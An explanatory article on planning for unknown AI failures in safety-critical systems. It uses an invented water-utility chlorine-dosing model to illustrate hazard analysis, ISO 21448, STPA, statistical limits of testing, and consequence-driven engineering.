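# Contingency planning for unknown AI failures in safety-critical systems

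## What unknown risk means and why AI failures cannot all be listed

Contingency planning for AI failures means deciding in advance what a system and its people will do when an AI component goes wrong. It matters most in safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, power grids, hospital equipment and water works, whose failure can kill or injure people or badly damage property or the environment. Engineers have long planned for breakdowns in such systems by listing the ways each part can fail and preparing for each one. Nobody can complete that list for an AI model, so some unknown risk remains, which is the risk from failure modes or situations that nobody has identified before they occur.

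In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting it faster than anyone can guard against the risks. They contrast a model failure at a bank, which may give a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with the failure of an AI control system at a water utility, which may leave the pipes dry. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in.

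### The basic terms

The example throughout is an imaginary water utility that draws from a river, and all its figures are invented. An AI model trained on several years of plant records uses the date and the flow, temperature, cloudiness and organic content of the incoming water to set a chlorine dose every minute. A valve then adds that dose as chlorine solution. The utility aims to have 1 milligram of chlorine per litre left in the water as it leaves the plant, because bacteria survive if there is too little and too much can harm the people who drink it.

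A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, whatever caused it. Under-chlorinated water in the supply pipes is a hazard even before anyone drinks it. A *fault* is a defect in a part, such as a scratched sensor lens or a mistake in the code. A *failure* is the event in which a part, or the whole system, stops doing its job. A fault can exist long before it causes a failure. A scratched lens may have no effect for months, then cause a false reading on the first muddy day. A *failure mode* is the way a part or system fails, such as a sensor reading high, reading low, freezing or going dead.

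A *safe state* is a condition, such as stopped or closed, in which the system can stay without causing harm. Here that would be a closed plant, with the town using water from its storage tank for the eight hours it lasts. *Fault tolerance* is the ability to stay safe or keep working when one part fails. If the utility installs three cloudiness sensors and uses the middle reading, one can go wrong without making the dose wrong. *Resilience* is the broader ability to absorb, adapt to and recover from disruption, including disruption nobody foresaw. The staff would show it if a chemical spill upstream fitted none of the procedures and they arranged tankers and a connection to the next town. The *contingency plan* is what the utility decided beforehand, including who switches the AI off, what fixed dose replaces it and who telephones the hospital.

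### How engineers list failures

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the traditional process that engineers follow for systems such as aircraft flight control. The engineers describe the environment and state what the system must do in it. They then search for circumstances that could lead to harm (hazard analysis) and write safety requirements to remove or reduce each hazard. They check the requirements against the hazards and repeat the analysis whenever a remedy introduces a new hazard, as a fire-suppression system in an electronics bay does. Next, they specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product meets the requirements, and assemble the evidence into a case for putting it into service.

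One widely used tool for this work is failure mode and effects analysis. A team goes through the components one at a time, writes down each way in which a component can fail, and traces causes and effects. In the classic form the team also scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. One row for the chlorine valve, with invented scores, might look like this (turned on its side to fit the page):

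| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and function | Dosing valve; admits chlorine solution at the commanded rate |
| Failure mode | Sticks open |
| Cause | Chemical deposits on the valve seat |
| Effect | Chlorine keeps flowing after the controller calls for less; over-chlorinated water enters the main |
| Existing detection | Chlorine analyser at the outlet, with an alarm above 3 milligrams per litre |
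| Scores | Severity 8, occurrence 3, detection 4 |
| Risk priority number | 8 × 3 × 4 = 96 |
| Action | Add a second shut-off valve that closes on the alarm |

Multiplying the scores is crude because it can rank a frequent nuisance above a rare catastrophe. A catastrophic but rare failure scored 10, 1 and 4 comes to 40, while a frequent nuisance scored 2, 8 and 5 comes to 80. The list of failures is more dependable than the ranking, at least for a valve, which can stick open, stick shut, leak, move slowly or move when it should not, and has few other ways to fail.

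Hazard analysis can miss dangerous failures even in systems without AI. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, the check that a product meets its requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, flight-control software that contained no AI and could push the nose down based on one sensor's reading. The developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in that sensor.

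### Why the list stays incomplete for a learned model

Suppose the team at the utility now reaches the row for the AI. Judged by its output, the model has about as few failure modes as the valve: the dose comes out too high, too low, late or not at all. The other entries in the row are the problem, because nobody can list the causes of a low dose, so nobody can say how often one will occur or what else will go wrong at the same time. A model that writes instructions for staff, or operates several machines at once, is harder still to analyze because it doesn't have a short list of possible outputs either.

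The causes stay open-ended for several reasons, and hypothetical failures at the plant illustrate most of them. One reason is that nobody has written down in full what the right dose is. The developers trained the model to hit the chlorine target at the outlet. After a storm, the river carries rotting leaves, which use up chlorine, and the model compensates with a larger dose. But chlorine also reacts with organic matter to form by-products that are unhealthy over long exposure, and the training target left those out, so the model meets its target while the water gets worse. An appendix to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary guide to managing such risks, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), lists this gap among the ways AI differs from other software: the "ground truth" for judging an output may be unavailable or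 may not exist.

The number of possible inputs is also too large to test. Ten sensors with a hundred distinguishable readings each allow 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. At a million tests a second, testing each combination once would take about three million years, even ignoring the order in which readings arrive. An ordinary dosing formula has just as many possible inputs, but an engineer can read the formula, see that the dose rises steadily with the flow, and check a few points. With a learned model, good results at two points do not guarantee good results between them.

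Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyze a hypothetical case of this kind in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. A car offers hands-off driving only on certain roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. Its perception software misjudges another road as suitable, so the feature switches on and the driver lets go of the wheel where they still need to steer. No part has broken. The conventional analysis, which looks for malfunctions, put the feature in the class that needs no special safety measures because it held the driver responsible. A second analysis, using a separate standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, found a hazard that could cause severe injury.

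Engineers also cannot work out a model's reasoning by inspecting its inner workings. For example, a tannery upstream might once have discharged its waste on weekdays, so the operators in the training records dosed higher on those days. A model trained on those records could learn to set the dose partly by the day of the week. If the tannery then moved its shifts to the weekend, the Saturday dose would be too low. The learned rule would be stored somewhere among a great many numerical weights, and researchers' tools can recover some of what a model has learned, but far from all of it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a serious obstacle because traditional verification depends largely on understanding how a product works in every circumstance.

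The component and its surroundings also change. A drought may force the utility to draw from a well whose water chemistry never appeared in the training data. Or the supplier may replace the model overnight with a version that performs better on average but worse in cold water, so the utility's list of failures describes a model it no longer uses. According to NIST's appendix, training data can become outdated, and intended or unintended changes during training can fundamentally alter how a system performs.

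Finally, failures come from combinations. Suppose the plant's data software fills any gap in a sensor's readings with the last good value, and the model holds the dose steady when the readings are steady. Each behavior is sensible, but together they keep the dose constant while a mudslide clouds the river and knocks out the sensor. People can add to the problem, since operators who have seen months of good doses may stop taking samples by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby write that one cause of failure in complex systems is that analysts draw the boundary around the equipment or the algorithm and leave out the people and services around it. They cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world.

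General-purpose models also complicate the division of labour. Their makers do not know where customers will use them, so they cannot do the early steps of describing the environment and analysing its hazards, as Bloomfield and Rushby observe. That work falls to whoever builds the application. The utility knows its river but lacks the supplier's knowledge of the model.

### Silent degradation

In silent degradation, an AI keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper mainly about financial firms, Shelby (2026) calls this the most important failure mode that existing resilience rules were not designed to detect. Those rules treat a service as either up or down and measure how long outages last. Shelby gives the hypothetical example of a credit-scoring model at a firm that expands into a new group of customers. The model still scores every application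 promptly, but its scores fit the new customers less and less well. The firm records no breach because the service never went down.

The same thing could happen at the water plant. An uptime monitor sends the model a request every minute and checks that a number comes back within two seconds. Over the years farmland has replaced forest upstream, and the river's organic content slowly rises above anything in the training records. Each week the dose falls short by another 0.02 milligrams per litre. After 26 weeks the shortfall is 0.52 milligrams per litre, about half the chlorine that should be left in the water. By then the monitor has logged about 262,000 successful checks and no failures. The analyser at the outlet doesn't help, because the team had the sticking valve in mind and gave it only a high alarm. To notice the problem, somebody would have to look at the chlorine reading and know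 what it should be.

### Unknown frequency and unknown failure

People use "unknown risk" loosely for two different situations. In the first, the analysis lists a failure but its frequency is uncertain. The utility may know that its new type of valve can stick, for example, but have no idea how often. Records from other plants will improve the estimate, and the second shut-off valve helps whatever the frequency is. In the second situation, the analysis doesn't list the failure, as with the tannery's shift change.

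A little notation shows why the difference matters. If the team has listed n failure modes, and mode i has a yearly probability pᵢ and causes harm cᵢ, then the expected yearly harm is roughly

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ + U

where U stands for everything not on the list. More data on valves narrows the estimate of one p. It does nothing to U, and a report that adds up only the listed terms in effect sets U to zero.

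In practice, the border between known and unknown risks is less sharp than in the formula. Engineers can know that models drift without foreseeing the particular change in land use that will cause it. Some omitted risks could also have been found. A faulty sensor is a familiar possibility, so the 737 case looks more like a failure to follow it up than a true surprise. It is hard to say how much of U consists of risks that could have been found, and people's view of this affects how much they expect from better analysis.

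Because a hazard is defined as a state, planners can sometimes guard against it without knowing everything that could cause it. A chlorine overdose can have countless causes, but a device that measures chlorine and shuts the valve can work without information about the cause.

### What NIST asks for

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Two of the manage provisions apply directly to unlisted failures. Under Manage 2.3, organisations follow procedures to "respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk when it is identified". Under Manage 2.4, they have mechanisms, and people who understand that it is their responsibility, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance or results do not fit its intended use. The utility would therefore need a procedure for problems outside its list, and someone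 on the night shift with the authority and the means to return to a fixed dose.

Both provisions take effect only after someone notices a problem, and silent degradation can go unnoticed for months. Under another provision, Measure 3.1, organizations should have staff and methods in place to look regularly for unanticipated risks. None of the three sets a time limit or specifies what should take over from the AI. NIST describes outcomes and leaves the means to the user, and it states that its companion Playbook of suggested actions is also voluntary. Shelby groups the framework with rules about whether an AI system deserves trust, rather than rules about whether the service survives without it. That division seems a little too neat, given Manage 2.3 and 2.4, but a utility could probably satisfy both on paper without ever having run the plant with the model switched off.

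The framework is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which appears in these provisions. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the administration is trying to substitute for "artificial intelligence". According to a trade-press report, *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft keeps the four functions and the 72 subcategories, and organisations that use version 1.0 will not need to change much. NIST is taking comments until 8 February 2027. A NIST concept note from April, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), announced guidance for infrastructure operators that will cover fail-safe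 operation and graceful degradation, which means that performance declines gradually and visibly rather than suddenly. The note invites contributions and sets no requirements.

### Four answers

People who work on this problem propose four main responses. Some want to find more failures before deployment, which at the water plant would mean testing the model on many more rivers, seasons and broken sensors. Others would limit the damage by putting independent safeguards where the consequences are worst, such as a simple device that caps the chlorine dose whatever the model's output. A third group would prepare people and organisations to adapt to surprises, for example by having operators practise dosing by hand and making a standing arrangement with the next town. A fourth would exclude AI from certain functions, so the model might forecast demand or schedule maintenance but would not be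 connected to the chlorine valve.

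## Finding failures before deployment, and how much testing can rule out

A failure that engineers find in testing harms nobody, and they can often fix it once for every copy of the system. The other three answers are ways to limit the harm from failures that do reach the public. Finding failures early helps with those too, because a team that knows about a failure can design a safeguard or a drill for it. Civil aviation is the best precedent. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, then decades of careful checking have worked, at least where engineers knew what to check.

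A deliberate search would find many of the surprises at the water utility. The engineers could take a thousand recorded days, change only the day of the week, and run the model again. A change in the dose would reveal the tannery shortcut, even if they had never heard of the tannery. They could freeze each sensor in a simulated plant, then freeze them in pairs during a simulated mudslide. They could also feed the model records from rivers that run through farmland. Each discovery moves a failure out of U, the unlisted part of the expected harm, and onto the list, where somebody can deal with it, but it is hard to know how much of U is left.

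### ISO 21448: shrinking the unknown

Carmakers have a detailed procedure for this kind of search. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a hands-off feature switching on when the car is on the wrong road. The cause may be an incomplete specification, or sensors and software that perform too poorly for the situation. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. It leaves electronic faults to an older standard, ISO 26262, and excludes cyberattacks.

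The procedure sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. It applies only to road vehicles, but the same sorting works for the water plant (with invented examples):

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Heavy rain clouds the river and the model raises the dose correctly | A sensor freezes during a mudslide; the team has found the problem but not fixed it |
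| Unknown | A rare alga appears upstream and makes no difference to the dose | The tannery moves its shifts to the weekend |

The aim is to reduce the risk from both hazardous groups (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems*).

Engineers start by specifying what the function should do and under what conditions. For a car, the conditions are the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. They then identify the hazards and decide how much remaining risk they will accept. Setting this limit before testing is sensible, because the results might tempt them to relax it.

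Next they look for weaknesses in the sensors and algorithms, and for the "triggering conditions" that expose them, such as low sun that blinds a camera. Each one they find moves a scenario from unknown to known. To make the scenario safe, they can improve the system, restrict its use (no driving in rain, for example), hand control to the driver or make misuse harder. Because a change can introduce new hazards, they update the specification and repeat the analysis.

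For known scenarios, engineers test the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and steering, and finally the whole car, then estimate the risk that remains. To find unknown scenarios, they need situations that weren't chosen because they looked dangerous, such as long drives on ordinary roads or randomly generated simulations. If something surprises them, they return to the analysis. A long run without surprises is evidence that few unknown hazards remain.

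Before release, the engineers compare the remaining risk with the limit they set at the start. According to ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, an industry summary of a draft of the standard, they need proof that the function is safe in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter other dangerous scenarios. After release, the maker monitors the cars for anything the analysis missed.

The release decision is the weak point, because nobody can count the scenarios they haven't thought of. Any claim that these scenarios are "sufficiently unlikely" has to rest on statistics, judgement or both.

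### STPA: starting from unsafe commands

Engineers following ISO 21448 search through situations, while those using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) search through commands. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, based STPA on the idea that safety means keeping a process under control, and that control can be lost without any part breaking.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, showing who or what commands each process and what feedback the process returns. Third, it identifies commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and fourth, it works out how each could occur.

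Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous. For the AI's control of the chlorine valve, they might produce this table (again with invented examples):

| Type of unsafe command | Example at the water plant |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The model does not raise the dose when dirty stormwater arrives |
| An unsafe command is given | The model raises the dose when the outlet already has too much chlorine |
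| A command comes too early or too late | The model raises the dose an hour after the stormwater has passed |
| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The model returns to the normal dose while stormwater is still coming in |

In a training example from IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, a chemical reactor's computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open. This is dangerous even though both valves are working properly.

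The last step often reveals a mismatch between the real process and the controller's internal model of it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose software works as designed but wrongly registers a landing, so the computer switches off the thruster while the craft is still in the air.

This approach suits a learned model because the table stays short even when the list of possible causes is endless. The utility can require that the dose never rise while the outlet reading is high, whatever made the model raise it. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) recommend the method for AI because a system can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. They apply it to a simple control loop and leave systems with several AI agents or self-modifying AI for later work.

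STPA depends on the team naming the right losses. If nobody at the utility mentions the by-products of chlorine, the table will omit the large doses that create them. The method also produces no probabilities, so a team can finish the table without learning whether the plant is safe enough to open.

### BMW's traffic-jam system

BMW's engineers tried to supply the missing numbers. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of the company's first Level 3 system. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. BMW's system lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The engineers chose the figures in the paper's worked examples for clarity, which made them less realistic.

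The engineers first set a limit on risk by comparison with human drivers. In the example, people driving for a billion hours cause 150 severe or fatal injuries, a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the system has to do better by a safety margin. The engineers then list hazardous behaviours without asking about causes, much as in STPA, and estimate each risk by multiplication:

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × chance of wrong behaviour × chance of collision × chance of injury

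They can respond to the result by accepting the risk, dropping the feature, or setting a safety requirement. They accept the risk of a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead because it is so rare. They drop automatic lane changes, which would need better sensors than they expect to have. They set a safety requirement for reacting to a vehicle that has stopped partly in the car's lane. The car meets one every 50 hours, and if it fails to react it will certainly crash, with a 10% chance of a death. To keep deaths from this cause below one per billion hours, the car must fail to react less than once in two million encounters.

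Showing this directly would take about two million staged encounters without a failure. The engineers instead use radar, camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) as three separate channels, each with its own neural network and training data. If two of the three request emergency braking, the car brakes, even if the software that normally drives has not reacted. This is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked safeguard overrides a complex component.

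Redundancy greatly reduces the amount of testing. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters the three channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. The engineers estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), which avoids treating a clean record as proof of perfection. That gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is

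p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 91,000. Testing the car as a whole would take roughly a hundred times as many encounters to support the same estimate.

This calculation depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background. If one encounter in 10,000 causes both to fail, the true failure rate is about nine times the calculated one, and a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The engineers therefore explicitly model the shared causes of failure they can identify.

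They also search for combinations of conditions. In one example with simulated data, they examine how an obstacle's position, its angle, the car's speed and rain affect the distance at which a sensor detects the obstacle. Changing one factor at a time takes 100 tests and misses the effect of the angle, because the angle matters only at high speed and these tests vary it only at low speed. Trying all 16 combinations of high and low values takes 96 tests and finds the effect.

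When the engineers put everything into a simulation of the partly blocked lane, this scenario alone produces 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the limit for all scenarios together. They trace most of the risk to the car's speed. Such obstacles appear when the next lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic in that lane.

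This case is a strong argument for prevention, because the engineers found and corrected a dangerous design on a computer. But they also write that, for hazard identification, "no approach known to us can claim completeness". A team at BMW therefore reviews every emergency stop manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock, and can shut the system down on stretches of road where incidents cluster. Werling and colleagues report that the system is performing as expected in service, but give no figures.

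### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

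p ≈ 3/n

A utility whose model has run for 1,000 days without a bad dose can say with 95% confidence that bad doses occur on fewer than about 1 in 333 days. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 days is too short a record to show that. This calculation assumes that those days resemble future days, that the model does not change, and that someone would have noticed a bad dose.

The same rule works for hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement for airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. According to the paper, this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Demonstrating that rate would take T failure-free hours, where 3/T = 10⁻⁹. That is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

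In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached an even larger number in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight. A unit that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

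Fixing bugs as testing finds them does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini examined the test record of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are rarer and fixing each of them helps less.

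Simulation helps more, especially for slow systems. The chlorine model sets one dose a minute, and a computer might test one in a tenth of a second. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, testing to their target would then take 1,900 years on one computer, or ten weeks on 10,000 computers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is now whether the test set-up is trustworthy, including the part that judges each answer right or wrong. For example, if the simulator leaves out a chemical reaction, simulating more storms will not reveal it.

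### From 275 million miles to Waymo's record

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/n rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. Driverless cars would therefore have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

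At the time, this was an argument that test driving alone could never settle the matter before the cars went on sale. Waymo's robotaxis have since driven almost as far in service. Waymo's published city totals add up to 271 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. The total through March was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet now adds around 50 million miles a quarter.

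Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, regardless of fault, than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain a gap of that size. If 3 is the right count, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is just under 8, which would still be a reduction of more than 85%. The comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark. An earlier study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, carefully matched vehicle types, road types and locations.

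So the record is strong evidence that these cars have had far fewer serious crashes on these streets than human drivers have. It is weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, and even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of the 275 million that their test requires. The record also may not hold in other places, since the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

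Software updates raise a different problem because the 271 million miles were spread across many versions. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo replaced its driving software every month. Each version would cover about 17 million miles, and a month without a serious crash would show only that such crashes were rarer than one in 5.7 million miles. The human benchmark is about one in 4.7 million, so such a month would barely show that the new version was better than a human driver. Miles driven by older versions are still some evidence if the versions are similar, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount.

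The rule also treats each mile as a separate trial, which is wrong for a fault that every car shares. If a faulty update could disable the brakes across a whole fleet, the relevant trials are updates or days, which are far fewer than miles. After 1,800 days without such an event, the rule puts the chance of one below about 1 in 600 per day, regardless of whether the fleet has ten cars or ten thousand.

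A system with a good reliability record can still have a large failure. Littlewood and Strigini note that the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990. That day, an error in an update shared by AT&T's long-distance switches disrupted the network for about nine hours, as much downtime as the requirement would allow in 180 years.

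### The chance that the next failure is a new kind

The 3/n rule applies when nothing has gone wrong. An operator with a long incident log can ask how likely the next incident is to be of a type that the log does not contain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out an estimate while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If the log has N incidents, and f₁ types have occurred exactly once, then

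chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ f₁/N

With 2,000 incidents, of which 60 are the only ones of their type, the estimate is 60/2,000, or 3%.

Of the 2,000 incidents in the log, 60 are of a type that appears only once. Each of these would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the other 1,999. Such incidents make up 3% of the log, so the next incident should have about a 3% chance of being a type not yet seen.

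This estimate helps a team decide whether to continue testing. If it falls from 20% to 3% over a year, the team is running out of new failures to find, at least under the conditions being tested. If it stays at 20%, the team still has many to find. The estimate depends on how people sort incidents. A team that files "valve stuck in January" and "valve stuck in July" as separate types will have more types that occur once, and so a higher estimate.

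The estimate also assumes that future incidents will come from the same mixture as past ones, but a new river source or a new model would change that mixture. The log omits incidents that nobody noticed, so it could look complete even if the system had been degrading undetected.

Above all, the estimate does not measure severity. Suppose a familiar incident at the utility costs $10,000 on average and a new type costs $5 million. Familiar types contribute $9,700 to the expected loss per incident (97% of $10,000), and new types contribute $150,000 (3% of $5 million). The Good-Turing formula can estimate the 3% from the log, but not the $5 million. It therefore helps with the probability part of U, as defined in the previous section, but not with the harm part.

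### The case for prevention after the arithmetic

Supporters of prevention can accept all of this and still object to the target, because few systems need a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. BMW's limit in the worked example is 150 times less strict because the engineers compare the car with human drivers. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk. In their 2011 article, they also deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

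A second reply is that engineers rarely start from ignorance. They know how similar products have performed, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with test results. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, earlier evidence counts as b hours of failure-free running. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)

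With no earlier evidence, b is zero, and a billion hours without a failure give only an even chance of another billion. Suppose the water utility's supplier has run the same model for a year at each of twenty other plants without a failure, and the engineers think half of this experience applies to their own river. Then b is 87,600 hours. After a month of local testing without a failure, they have an even chance of about ten more years without one, compared with one more month if they had only the local test.

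Nearly all of that confidence comes from the judgement that half the experience applies. If only a twentieth applies, the ten years shrinks to about one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two software products or two problems are. In their example, someone who wants to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of testing must essentially have believed that claim before testing began.

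Relying on a good development process as evidence has the same problem. If a company's last ten projects all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the next project has an estimated 11/12 chance of meeting its target. Even with this good record, the remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing the target is high for a system that could poison a town.

The third reply is redundancy, but its benefit depends on how independently the redundant versions fail. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's safety by a factor of about 1,000.

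*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

For some components, the most promising approach is to make them simple enough to check completely. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that engineers should favour designs that make it easier to collect evidence, and noted that a nuclear protection system could in principle consist of a few lines of code. Evidence that such a program contains no errors can justify more confidence than any feasible number of test hours. The utility could use this approach for a device that closes the chlorine valve when the level exceeds 3 milligrams per litre, although a proof about the device's code would not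 cover a faulty chlorine sensor. The utility has no comparable way to check the model that sets the dose.

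## Deciding where protection matters most by starting from the worst outcomes

The utility can list the outcomes it could not accept, even though it can never list every way its chlorine model might fail. The plant might send out water with far too much or too little chlorine, send out no water, burst a main or injure its own staff. A planner can write this list without knowing anything about neural networks, and the list stays much the same when the supplier replaces the model.

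The list is short because the harm has to pass through physical equipment, and the plant has a limited number of pumps, pipes and chlorine tanks. An AI that writes to thousands of people or works freely across the internet isn't limited in this way, so its worst outcomes are harder to list. This section's approach therefore works best for AI that controls machinery.

### Idaho National Laboratory's four phases

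The most detailed version of this approach comes from defence against sabotage. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), Idaho National Laboratory's own history of the method, recounts that the laboratory's researchers spent years closing security holes in American energy systems before deciding that they could never close them all. In 2016 the laboratory proposed starting from the worst outcomes instead. It assumed that a skilled attacker who targets an organisation will get in, so the organisation should identify the events it could not bear and, where possible, change its equipment so that no computer command can cause them.

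*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to begin by setting a threshold, such as an outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair. The team then lists events that would cross it, drawing on past human errors, engineering failures and natural disasters as well as attacks, and keeps only those that someone could cause through a computer. It does not estimate how likely an attack is, and it assumes that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and has plenty of money.

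The team then gives each event a score of 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The worked example is a real breakdown at a new power plant, with no attacker involved. The plant lost its control system during a power interruption, two oil pumps failed to start, and a steam turbine ran down without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million and the owner lost another $30 million in income.

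| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Number of systems affected | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Doubt about the restored system | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 38 of 70 (54%) |

These weights reflect an electricity company's concern with long, widespread outages and would suit a water utility poorly. An accident that kills several people but scores 1 on everything except safety gets 22 points out of 70, or 31%, well below the turbine that killed nobody. Raising the safety weight to 3 lifts the fatal accident only to 36%, against 52% for the turbine. The method also allows the utility to lower the other weights, but it would be simpler to list any event that could kill people, whatever its total. The events that remain after this phase are *high-consequence events*, outcomes so harmful that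 planners protect against them however unlikely their causes seem.

For each event, the team maps the dependencies by starting with the component that would directly cause it and working backwards through everything that can influence that component. At the water plant, an overdose traces back to the chlorine valve, its controller, and then the AI model. The model depends on the sensors, the software that fills gaps in their readings, and the supplier who sends updates. The map also includes maintenance contractors and purchasing. The finished file would help a saboteur, so Freeman and colleagues want a plan for protecting it in place before anyone collects the data.

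The team now takes the attacker's role and writes out plausible ways to cause the event, including how to reach each device, what to do there, when to do it and what would trigger it. Freeman and colleagues compare the many possible routes to branches that meet at a tree's trunk. Defenders should look for the points where the routes meet. In one study that Oberhaus describes, the laboratory and a gas company examined thousands of miles of pipeline to see how an attacker could starve power stations of fuel. They narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices.

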